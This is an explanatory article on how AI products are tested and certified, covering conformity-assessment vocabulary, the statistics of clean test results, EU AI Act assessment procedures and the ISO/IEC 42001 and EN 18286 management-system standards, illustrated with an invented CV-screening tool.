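# Compliance Testing and Certification of AI Products

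## What testing and certification mean, and who is asking for them

In compliance testing and certification, a maker, a customer or an independent body checks whether an AI product meets stated requirements and records the result in writing. The requirements can come from a law, a technical standard or a purchase contract. AI products already go through such procedures in medicine, road transport and hiring, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models have begun to give outside assessors access. Engineers and regulators first developed these methods for manufactured goods, whose units are much alike and stay as they left the factory. An AI product, by contrast, can respond differently to two inputs that look alike to a person, and its maker can replace it overnight.

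### Five activities and one invented product

Testing and certification are both forms of conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), an international standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the term as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation. The definition does not cover whether the requirements are the right ones. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element, a pot can pass and still be dangerous.

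Suppose a company sells a CV-screening tool that scores each application against the job description, and the employer's recruiters interview the highest-scoring applicants. The five terms below refer to activities that would each examine something different, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

| Activity | What the assessor does | With the CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measures one or more characteristics by a set procedure | Runs 3,000 CVs through the tool and counts the qualified applicants who score too low |
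| Inspection | Examines the object and judges it against requirements, in part by professional judgement | Visits an employer and checks that the right version is running and that a recruiter can overrule a score |
| Audit | Collects records and other information and compares them with requirements fixed in advance | Reads the maker's files on training data, complaints and corrections |
| Certification | Reviews the evidence as an independent body, decides, and issues a written statement | Certifies that a named version of the tool meets a named standard |
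| Accreditation | Confirms that a testing or certifying body is competent and impartial | Checks that the certifier's staff understand both hiring and machine learning |

Testing, inspection and audit produce evidence, and certification is a decision about that evidence. In a sales brochure, "tested by an independent laboratory" is therefore a weaker claim than "certified", because the laboratory may have reported poor results. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, conveys assurance but does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. An employer whose certified tool discriminates therefore cannot assume that the certificate will be a defence. Many schemes also include surveillance, in which the assessor repeats some of the checks after issuing the certificate and can suspend or withdraw it.

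### Who does the checking

When the CV tool's maker checks its own product, the assessment is first-party, and the resulting statement is called a declaration. An outside consultant who carries out an internal audit under the maker's control is still doing first-party work. When an employer tests the tool before buying it, the assessment is second-party. This category covers anyone with a user's interest in the product, and ISO/IEC include regulators who act for consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. Certification is third-party by definition, so "self-certification" is a contradiction in this vocabulary.

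Carnahan and Phelps write that self-declaration generally suits products where the consequences of a failure are low, where the law punishes makers who sell nonconforming goods, or where those goods can be taken off the market. The CV tool meets the last condition reasonably well, since the maker can switch it off. But it does badly on the first, because a wrongly rejected applicant loses a job opportunity and will probably never learn why.

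Accreditation bodies check independent certifiers. They declare their own compliance with ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, and staff from similar bodies in other countries may assess them, but there is no final authority above them.

### A certificate for the product or for the company

A product certificate for the CV tool would rest on an examination of the tool, while a management-system certificate would cover how the company sets objectives, assigns responsibility, keeps records and corrects mistakes. Familiar management-system certificates are those to ISO 9001, for quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, for information security. An auditor would ask the CV company whether somebody is responsible for biased scores, whether there is a procedure for testing a new version before release, and whether the records show that staff followed it. A company with a mediocre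 tool could pass if it manages the tool in an orderly way. A buyer who reads "ISO-certified" on a website should therefore ask what the certifier examined. ISO's *Conformity assessment*, a web page for the public, refers anyone who wants a certificate to external bodies, so the certifier will not have been ISO itself.

*Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), by the European standards organisations CEN-CENELEC, makes a serious argument that, for software, a management-system certificate is not inferior to a product certificate. Under the EU's earlier medical-device rules, notified bodies (the independent assessors that member states designate) expected makers of software devices to submit their whole quality system for assessment, because nobody can test software exhaustively. The current rules no longer require this, but CEN-CENELEC know of no software maker that has chosen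 a route without it. Testing covers only a sample of a product's behaviour, so an assessor who wants some confidence about the rest has to look at how the company builds and monitors the product.

Assessors have their own standards, which make up the rest of the 17000 family. ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing laboratories, 17020 to inspection bodies, 17065 to bodies that certify products, and 17021-1 to bodies that certify management systems. ANSI's *ISO Management System Standards vs. Conformity Assessment Standards (Part 1)* points out that these are easy to mistake for management-system standards, because both kinds require internal audits, competent staff and corrective action. They differ in who has to comply. The CV company follows ISO 9001, and its product certifier follows ISO/IEC 17065. CEN-CENELEC identify 17065 as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk systems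 under the EU's AI Act.

### What a passed test shows

Suppose the maker runs n independent test cases and the tool fails none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. The maker can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n, which is 0.1% after 3,000 clean cases and 1% after 300. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the same rule when a trial records no case of a particular side effect.

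The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true failure rate were exactly 0.1%, about one in twenty runs of 3,000 cases would still show no failures. For an employer that receives 500,000 applications a year, a 0.1% rate would mean about 500 failures. A single failure among the 3,000 cases raises the bound to about 0.16%, and the maker would then need to test about 4,750 cases in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 0.1%.

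Clean test results are weak evidence about rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantified this for safety tests in which assessors try to provoke harmful answers from a model. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without giving one, so AdvBench, a public benchmark with 520 prompts, is more than large enough to test for that rate. It is much too small for a rate of 0.1%. Kaur compared that rate with one half as high and found that 520 clean answers multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. When a rate below about 1.4 in 100,000 is compared with half that rate, even 100,000 clean answers fail to halve the odds.

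Kaur does not conclude that benchmarks are worthless, which seems right. An assessor can calculate before the test which claims a clean result would support. A more effective attack procedure can also help, as an alternative to more prompts. If a procedure succeeds nine times in ten against an unsafe model but only one time in ten against a safe one, a single failed attempt provides about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. These success rates are illustrative, and someone would have to establish them for a real procedure before relying on the result.

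The 3/n rule holds only if the test cases resemble real use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a system that tells cats from dogs and recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a sample of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a sample of 100 cats and 900 dogs. In Germany, which has about four cats to every three dogs, it would be right 90.7% of the time. Wiesbrock proposes that the customer and the maker agree on a statistical description of the intended setting, so that testers can draw their cases in the right proportions. For the CV tool, the cases should match the actual mix of occupations, languages, career breaks and badly formatted files. They should also be separate cases, because 3,000 CVs that a script makes by changing the names on thirty originals are much closer to thirty cases than to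 3,000.

The system must also stay the same, because once the maker retrains the tool or replaces its underlying language model, the 3,000 results are for a version that is no longer on sale.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure, which the formula does not show. For a CV tool, two experienced recruiters may disagree about the same applicant. Some faults do not show up in single cases. If the tool scores men a few points higher than equally qualified women, each score may look defensible, and a tester will see the problem only by comparing the groups.

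### Who wants proof

US opinion polls show high support for outside checks on AI, though the level depends a good deal on the question. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 US adults surveyed on 18 and 19 June 2026 favoured requiring independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 11% opposed it. A week earlier, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US policy group, asked 1,007 likely voters a related question after presenting the arguments that powerful systems need checking like other products that affect public safety, and that a formal review could create red tape and slow innovation. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 65% supported a formal safety review before release, 19% opposed it and 15% were unsure. When asked to choose between required and voluntary government review, 65% preferred required and 22%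 voluntary.

The gap between 89% and 65% is probably due partly to the counter-arguments and the "not sure" option. It may also reflect who would do the reviewing. In a nationally representative Gallup survey from 2025, 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests before release, while 48% wanted the government to run them and 37% wanted each company to (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

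In a later poll, reported in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% favoured requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) gives the sample as 1,202 US adults, interviewed from 24 to 27 September. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which helps to explain why people are not satisfied with a company's own word. The day before the results came out, President Trump announced an agreement with industry executives on voluntary measures, including third-party assessments of models, in place of new federal rules. All these polls are American and cover AI companies in general or the most powerful models, so they are weak evidence about what people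 want for a CV-screening tool.

Buyers have a more practical reason. An employer cannot judge the CV tool by looking at it, and a sales demonstration is short. If the tool handles all 20 CVs in a demonstration correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%. An employer that uses the tool sees how the people it hired turn out, but hears nothing more of the good applicants it turned away. The seller knows more, or could find out. Economists call this asymmetric information, and it can drive careful sellers out of a market. Suppose one company spends heavily on testing and repair and another spends nothing. If buyers cannot tell the products apart, they will pay the same for both, and the careful company will never earn its money back. A certificate helps only if the careless company cannot get one as easily. Some large customers insist on testing. The National Academies, which advise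 the US government on science, note that a customer may require independent testing as a condition of sale.

To price liability cover for the CV company, an insurer needs narrower information about how often the tool will cause a loss and how much each loss will cost. Motor insurers can consult decades of claims, but a new AI product has few or none, so a failure rate from an independent laboratory is a partial substitute. A bare "pass" is much less useful, because the insurer needs a number to set the premium. The insurer also has to consider whether many of its clients depend on the same underlying model, since one fault could then lead them all to claim at once, and a certificate for a single product doesn't necessarily cover that risk.

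Regulators use certification to oversee more products than they could examine themselves. They set the requirements, and private laboratories and certifiers do most of the examining. Carnahan and Phelps describe how the US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing of children's products and combines it with penalties, market checks and recalls. For radio transmitters, the Federal Communications Commission relies on private certifiers and requires them to recheck samples of certified devices, taken from suppliers or the market, and report every year. A certifier can buy a radio in a shop, but a CV-screening tool that runs on its maker's servers is harder to sample. The certifier would need the maker's cooperation even to know which version it was testing.

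## The EU AI Act: assessment before sale

From 2 December 2027, a company will have to carry out a conformity assessment before selling a CV-screening tool in the European Union. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, requires this. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, which they adopted on 8 July and which entered into force on 27 July, changed the Act's assessment rules.

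Only high-risk AI systems need the assessment, and responsibility for it lies with the provider, the party that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name. An employer that uses the tool in its work is the deployer. The provider must meet requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must have a quality management system. The Act sets no pass marks for these requirements. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, should supply the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

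### Which systems count as high-risk

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because of its use or because it belongs to a regulated product. Annex III groups the sensitive uses into eight areas. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, gives CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification among its examples.

A provider can avoid the high-risk label for a listed use if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, documents it and registers the system in an EU database. A market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products already on sale, can later disagree. The CV-screening tool is unlikely to be exempt, because the exemption excludes listed systems that profile people,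 and scoring applicants will normally count as profiling.

A general-purpose chatbot that recruiters use to summarise CVs is harder to classify. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems, with all the duties of that role. The paper is part of a series from CERRE, a think tank on regulation. CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft supported the series.

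The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address these boundary cases. The Commission published them on 19 May after missing a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The law firm Osborne Clarke thinks the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect, and that the draft would bring more regulated products into scope than businesses may have assumed (*European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026).

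Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and EU product law already requires a third-party assessment of that product. Since the 2026 amendment, software that only shortens the waiting time for a lift is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. The amendment also means that a third-party assessment required only for reasons other than safety, such as radio interference, no longer counts.

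Article 43 does not apply to products covered by the laws listed in Section B of the Act's first annex. Section B included the laws on vehicles and aircraft from the start, and the amendment moved the machinery law there. The Commission must now write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Three products under Article 43

The provider of the CV-screening tool follows the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines its technical documentation against the rules for high-risk systems. It also checks that its development process and its post-market monitoring (the evidence it collects on how the tool performs in use) match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the tool. No outside body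 has to review the file before the first sale, so this is a first-party assessment, and the buyer gets a declaration but no certificate. The same procedure applies to every listed use outside biometrics, including education, credit and law enforcement.

Annex VI does not specify how many CVs the provider must run through the tool or how far men's and women's scores may differ. One provider could test 300 CVs and another 30,000, and both could sign the same declaration. The Act does meet one of Carnahan and Phelps's conditions for self-declaration, with penalties of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of a provider's obligations. But penalties deter only if a regulator is likely to find the fault, and a rejected applicant will seldom have anything concrete to report.

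Suppose a second company sells a face-recognition system that compares faces in a stadium's camera footage with a list of banned fans. Software that only verifies a person's claimed identity, such as face unlock on a phone, is not on the Act's high-risk list. Biometrics is the only area on that list where Article 43 can require a provider to use a notified body. If the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place, it may choose between Annex VI and Annex VII. Otherwise it must use Annex VII. Separate rules apply to systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities.

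If the rules applied today, the stadium system's provider would have no choice. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists one standard as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

Under Annex VII, the notified body audits the provider's quality management system and examines the AI system's technical documentation. It can ask for the training and test data, demand further evidence, and run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. If the provider meets all the requirements, the body issues a certificate that is valid for at most four years. It then audits the quality management system periodically and can run more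 tests of the product if it sees fit.

The third product is software that marks suspected tumours on chest scans. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III according to purpose and risk, and standard devices in class IIa or above need assessment by a notified body. This requirement also makes the scan software high-risk under the AI Act. Its provider follows the medical-device procedure, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment. A provider with a quality system for medical devices can add the elements the AI Act requires to that system.

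| | CV-screening tool | Stadium face recognition | Scan-reading software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | Listed use: employment | Listed use: biometrics | Medical device that needs a notified body |
| Procedure | Annex VI | Annex VII, unless the provider fully applies standards and chooses Annex VI | Medical-device procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added |
| Assessor before sale | The provider | A notified body | A notified body |
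| Scheduled outside checks after sale | None | Periodic audits, with further tests possible | Periodic audits, with further tests possible |
| Rules apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### Objections from the German accreditation body

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how well these procedures suit AI. The four authors work at DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, but write in their own names. DAkkS accredits certifiers and would have more work if the law required more third-party assessment, though readers can check most of the argument against the legal texts. The article appeared on 17 July 2026, after the amendment's adoption, but the journal had accepted it in March, so it assesses the Commission's proposal and not the final law.

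They listed the product laws to which Article 43(3) refers and worked out which assessment procedures each law allows for which products. Most of these laws draw on a common set of eight modules, A to H, which range from pure self-assessment to a full quality audit. Each module appeared in at least one law. Module H1, the variant that most resembles the Annex VII procedure, was available only for lifts and cableways. For many other products, a manufacturer could choose a combination such as modules B and C, in which a notified body examines the design or a specimen and the manufacturer then ensures that production matches it. Neither module includes an audit of the company's quality management.

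A single examination of the product may be enough for a toy whose units are all alike. Jacobs and colleagues argue that it is inconclusive for an AI system, because the system may keep learning or behave in ways that nobody could predict by inspecting it. Like CEN-CENELEC on medical software, they want the assessor to examine the company too, and to return later to check whether it corrects its problems.

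The Commission's proposal for the amendment would have added an assessment of the quality management system for all these products. It would also have deleted the sentence under which notified bodies examine the AI system's documentation and, where necessary, test the system. For products that go through module H, which covers quality assurance only, an assessor could then have approved the organisation without testing the AI. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that this reversed the old weakness.

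The final Article 43(3) avoids both problems. The assessor must evaluate the quality management system, and the points of Annex VII on examining documentation, further testing, access to the model and surveillance still apply. The complaint about products without a quality audit therefore largely no longer applies. The change is probably small for medical software, where such audits are already the norm, and should matter more for toys, boats and radio equipment.

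Some product laws let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. The amended article keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI, provided the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. But notified bodies carry out the quality audits and surveillance in Annex VII, so it is unclear who would do this for a product without one. The question will not arise in practice until those standards or specifications exist.

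The objection about borrowed risk classes still applies after the amendment. Whether AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk still depends on whether the product law requires a third-party assessment, and legislators mostly wrote those laws without AI in mind. If a manufacturer adds an AI safety component to a product that has never needed outside assessment, the AI Act's requirements do not apply, even if the component makes the product much more dangerous. According to Recital 64 of the Act, sectoral law does not deal with risks specific to AI. The Machinery Regulation partly remedies this by requiring third-party assessment of machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning, but Jacobs and colleagues found nothing comparable in most of the other laws.

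The EU borrowed the classes to spare manufacturers two separate assessments of one product, which was a sensible reason. Legislators can fix the product laws one at a time, as they did for machinery, but until they do, the classification will miss some products it should cover.

Custom-made medical devices are a narrower gap. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, most of them need no third-party assessment even when they fall into a high risk class, except for class III implants. Custom-made diagnostic software whose errors could kill a patient can therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. The amendment's new wording on safety components does not close this gap either, because the software would still fail the condition about third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues call for an urgent correction. Few products are probably affected for now, since a custom-made device is made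 to a prescription for a particular patient, but AI could make such devices more common.

The lack of continuing checks under Annex VI seems the most serious of the surviving objections, because that procedure covers nearly all the listed uses. The provider of the CV-screening tool assesses its own quality system once, and no outside body later checks whether the company follows it. The provider must keep monitoring the tool, and a regulator can ask for the results, but nobody has to review them on a schedule. Jacobs and colleagues add that a CE mark does not protect a provider from product liability claims, so a company that relies on a light assessment carries some of the risk itself.

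### When an update requires a new assessment

A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Schnurr explains that, under the Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules, the provider can skip tests on aspects that the change does not affect, and can treat a software update as maintenance if compliance stays the same.

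Under Article 43(4), a change in a system that continues to learn after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The system must stay within the limits the provider set then.

Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them. The retailer then becomes the provider of the modified system and must carry out a new conformity assessment. Since the 2026 amendment, the vendor must give such a customer technical documentation, information on known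 failures and access for testing.

More ordinary changes are much harder to classify. The department might use the tool for every vacancy in the company, or retrain it on the past year's applications, which could shift scores between demographic groups. It might lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page, which would change who gets interviews without changing any code or training data. Or the vendor might replace the language model with a newer one that is much more or less accurate. Schnurr leaves these cases open because the answer depends on what the first assessment covered.

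Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can at the outset. A plan that says "We may replace the language model" sets no limit on the effects of the change. A more useful plan would commit the provider to running the same 3,000 test cases on the new model, and to holding it back if any qualified applicant scores too low or if the gap between men's and women's scores exceeds a stated figure. The Act's general definition requires only that the provider foresaw or planned the change, so how broad a description can be will depend largely on how strictly regulators read those words.

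A vague plan is much more likely to pass under Annex VI than under outside review. The CV-screening tool's provider writes the plan, approves it under Annex VI and later decides whether an update falls within it. The stadium system's provider must show its documentation to a notified body and report any later change that could affect compliance. The body then decides whether to carry out a new assessment or supplement the existing certificate.

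Even a careful plan covers only one product, which can cause problems when products are connected. In Schnurr's hospital example, one vendor's software estimates each patient's risk before an operation. A second vendor's software monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds, with tighter limits for high-risk patients. The first vendor recalibrates its software on newer data, under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. The alarm software now receives scores with a different distribution from those its maker tested it on, so it may work less well even though it has not changed. The case is hypothetical, but hospitals do connect software in this way. Neither product has undergone a substantial modification, and under that definition nobody is responsible for assessing the combination.

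In June 2026 the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission's draft guidelines of May cover only classification. Schnurr suggests both criteria for judging when a change affects compliance and lists of changes that do and do not qualify, modelled on the EU's existing guidance for medical-device software. CERRE's *Rules for high-risk AI systems under the AI Act* asks the AI Office for the same kind of examples. Criteria alone would not settle whether replacing a language model counts as a substantial modification, which is probably what providers of hiring tools most need to know.

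### Who will do the assessing

A body needs a designation from a member state to assess AI systems under the Act, and the designation covers only certain kinds of system. The 2026 amendment introduced a list of codes to specify these kinds. Some codes refer to the product or the biometric use, with separate codes for remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. Others refer to the technology, such as image processing, generative AI or agentic AI. A body that is competent to assess face recognition does not automatically qualify to assess an agent built on a language model.

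A firm count of designated bodies is hard to find. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog*, a news item, describes the German testing company DEKRA as the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems. DEKRA would also need a designation before it could issue certificates under Annex VII. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some member states were behind in appointing the authorities that handle designations. That report dates from August 2025 at the latest, so the position may have improved, but the European Parliament and Council still gave late national preparations as a reason for the amendment in July 2026. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that conformity assessment before sale was on the agenda when the European AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, met on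 17 September.

To prevent a shortage, the amended Article 43(3) lets bodies already notified under laws such as the Medical Devices Regulation assess AI in the products those laws cover. Their notification must have included checks of certain requirements, mainly on independence and expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

According to a recital in the amendment, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it in January 2028, about six months before the rules for regulated products begin to apply. The article itself sets a deadline only for submitting the application, so a body with a pending application might be able to carry on. If not, makers of medical devices would depend on member states completing the designations within those six months.

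Under Article 75, the AI Office supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions that include regulated products and critical infrastructure. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. When such a system needs a third-party assessment before sale, Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for the assessment. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task if the body performs badly. The provider pays the body directly.

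This will mostly concern biometric systems, since no other listed use can require a notified body. One example is an emotion-recognition product that a developer builds on its own language model. The arrangement partly answers an older criticism, which Jacobs and colleagues mention, that the Act relies on private assessors under contract to the companies they assess. The company still pays, but the Commission assigns the assessor its task. Most providers that need a notified body will still hire one themselves.

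### Costs and the postponement

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems. This figure comes from a news site's account and is not the price of a notified body's certificate. The burden depends heavily on sales. A vendor with 200 customers could recover €40,400 by charging each about €200, while a hospital that develops a system for its own use would bear the whole cost. The amendment lets smaller companies submit simplified technical documentation on a form that notified bodies must accept.

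High-risk rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In the amendment's recitals, the European Parliament and Council justify the delay on the grounds that standards were late, many national authorities were not ready, and companies would have faced much higher costs if they had had to comply without either. The standards were indeed late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and European Parliament Research notes that the standards organisations missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. Some in industry also want simpler rules. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* describes a conference panel in Barcelona that called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products.

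Jacobs and colleagues, by contrast, argue that legislators have put avoiding extra burdens ahead of responding adequately to the risks. Their criticism concerns the assessment procedures, but it also applies to the postponement. Job applicants will wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection against faulty screening tools because institutions and companies were not ready.

The argument from missing standards is also stronger for some products than for others. The provider of the CV-screening tool may use Annex VI whether or not standards exist, so their absence never prevented it from complying. But the provider had to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means, at the risk that a regulator would later disagree. The provider of the stadium system was worse off because, without standards, it needed a notified body and could not lawfully have sold the system if none had been designated.

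The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules only when standards and guidance were available. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which give companies certainty but don't ensure that the standards will be ready in time. Some of the guidance is also due late. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to explain how the Act fits with the product laws, and until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for post-market monitoring plans, three months before the first of the new dates.

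Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private employer could therefore buy a CV-screening tool that went on sale in November 2027 and use it for years without any conformity assessment, as long as the vendor's updates do not significantly change its design. The original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so the missing guidelines will also determine how long older products stay exempt.

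## Certifying the organisation: ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

The maker of the CV-screening tool can already get a certificate for the way it manages AI, although it does not have to sign an AI Act declaration until December 2027. The usual choice is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023. CEN and CENELEC have since written a European standard on the same subject, EN 18286, which became the first harmonised standard under the Act in October 2026. Both standards apply to the company, and an auditor can assess it against either one without testing the tool on any CVs.

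### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, so a company with a quality or security certificate will recognise much of it. It also requires managers to adopt an AI policy. The company must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat those risks, and assess how the systems could affect individuals and society.

An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, testing, suppliers and information for users. The company compares its own measures with this list and writes a "statement of applicability", naming the controls it uses and justifying any it leaves out.

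ISO/IEC 42001 does not set performance levels for AI systems. One control requires the company to define how it will test its AI systems and which criteria it will use. The CV company might allow the average scores of equally qualified men and women to differ by two points out of a hundred, or by ten. In either case, the auditor would check that the company had a reason for the figure, ran the test and acted on the result. A good auditor would probably question a ten-point limit, but could not cite a stricter one from the standard.

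### From application to renewal

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, contains the general rules for such an audit. The company first proposes a scope, which sets out the activities, sites and AI systems that its management system covers. The scope could include the CV tool and leave out a chatbot that the company sells to the same employers. The certifier then estimates how many days the audit will take and chooses a team.

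In stage 1, the auditors review the documents and judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. They might find that the impact assessment covers privacy but never mentions applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects. The company can correct this gap before stage 2.

Stage 2 is the main audit. It usually takes place at the company's offices, though auditors can do some of it remotely. They interview staff and check the answers against the records. For example, they might pick the March release of the tool, ask for its test report, find out who approved it, and check what happened after an applicant complained in April.

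Auditing relies on sampling, as product testing does, and has the same limits. Suppose a company made forty releases in a year and skipped the tests for four of them. Auditors who pick four releases at random will miss all four untested ones 64% of the time. They can do better by choosing releases that look risky, such as one that went out the day before a trade fair.

The auditors classify each failure to meet the standard as major or minor. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system works, for instance if nobody tests new versions. Before the certifier can issue a certificate, the company must correct the nonconformity and the certifier must verify the correction. If the certifier cannot verify it within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, such as a missing signature on one test report, the company only needs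 an acceptable plan for correcting it. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to certify the company.

The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit and reassess the whole management system before renewal. Between visits, the company must tell the certifier about major changes to its organisation, scope or management system. A new language model inside the CV tool does not necessarily count as a major change. The company can release it without waiting for the next audit, when the auditors will check whether the company followed its own procedure for changes.

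ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO and IEC published in July 2025, adds rules for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. It covers how to calculate the length of an audit and what audit teams need to know about AI. An auditor experienced only in quality management may not notice that a company tested its model on the data used to train it.

### What AI companies' certificates cover

Several well-known certificates are older than ISO/IEC 42006. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 that covered Bedrock (access to models from several developers), Q Business (a workplace assistant), Textract (document reading) and Transcribe (speech-to-text). Anthropic announced a certificate for its AI management system in January 2025, and Microsoft followed that year with one covering Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat.

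Amazon's certificate for Bedrock concerns how Amazon manages the service. An employer that builds a hiring tool on Bedrock gets no assurance from it about the underlying model, which another company may have trained. Even where the certified company trains its own models, the certificate contains no error rates, safety test results or judgement on whether a particular model was fit for release.

A buyer who wants to know more should ask for the scope and the statement of applicability, and then for the test results.

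### EN 18286 and the presumption of conformity

EN 18286 starts from the AI Act. In its October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), "quality" means compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. Adam Leon Smith writes in his commentary on the draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, that this surprises many people who do not know regulatory quality systems. The provider must identify the legal requirements that apply to it and write a strategy for meeting them. Other clauses cover design, testing, data, suppliers, post-market monitoring and serious incidents. Changes to AI systems and changes to the management system have separate clauses.

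CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a provider that follows a cited standard must still comply with the law, but can point to a shared method that the Commission has already accepted instead of justifying each part of its own.

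How far this protection extends depends on the standard's "Z annex", which every harmonised standard has to match its clauses to provisions of the law. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague match weakens the presumption and invites litigation. In EN 18286, Annex ZA is meant to cover Article 17, on the provider's quality management system. The requirements for the AI system itself are separate, in Articles 8 to 15.

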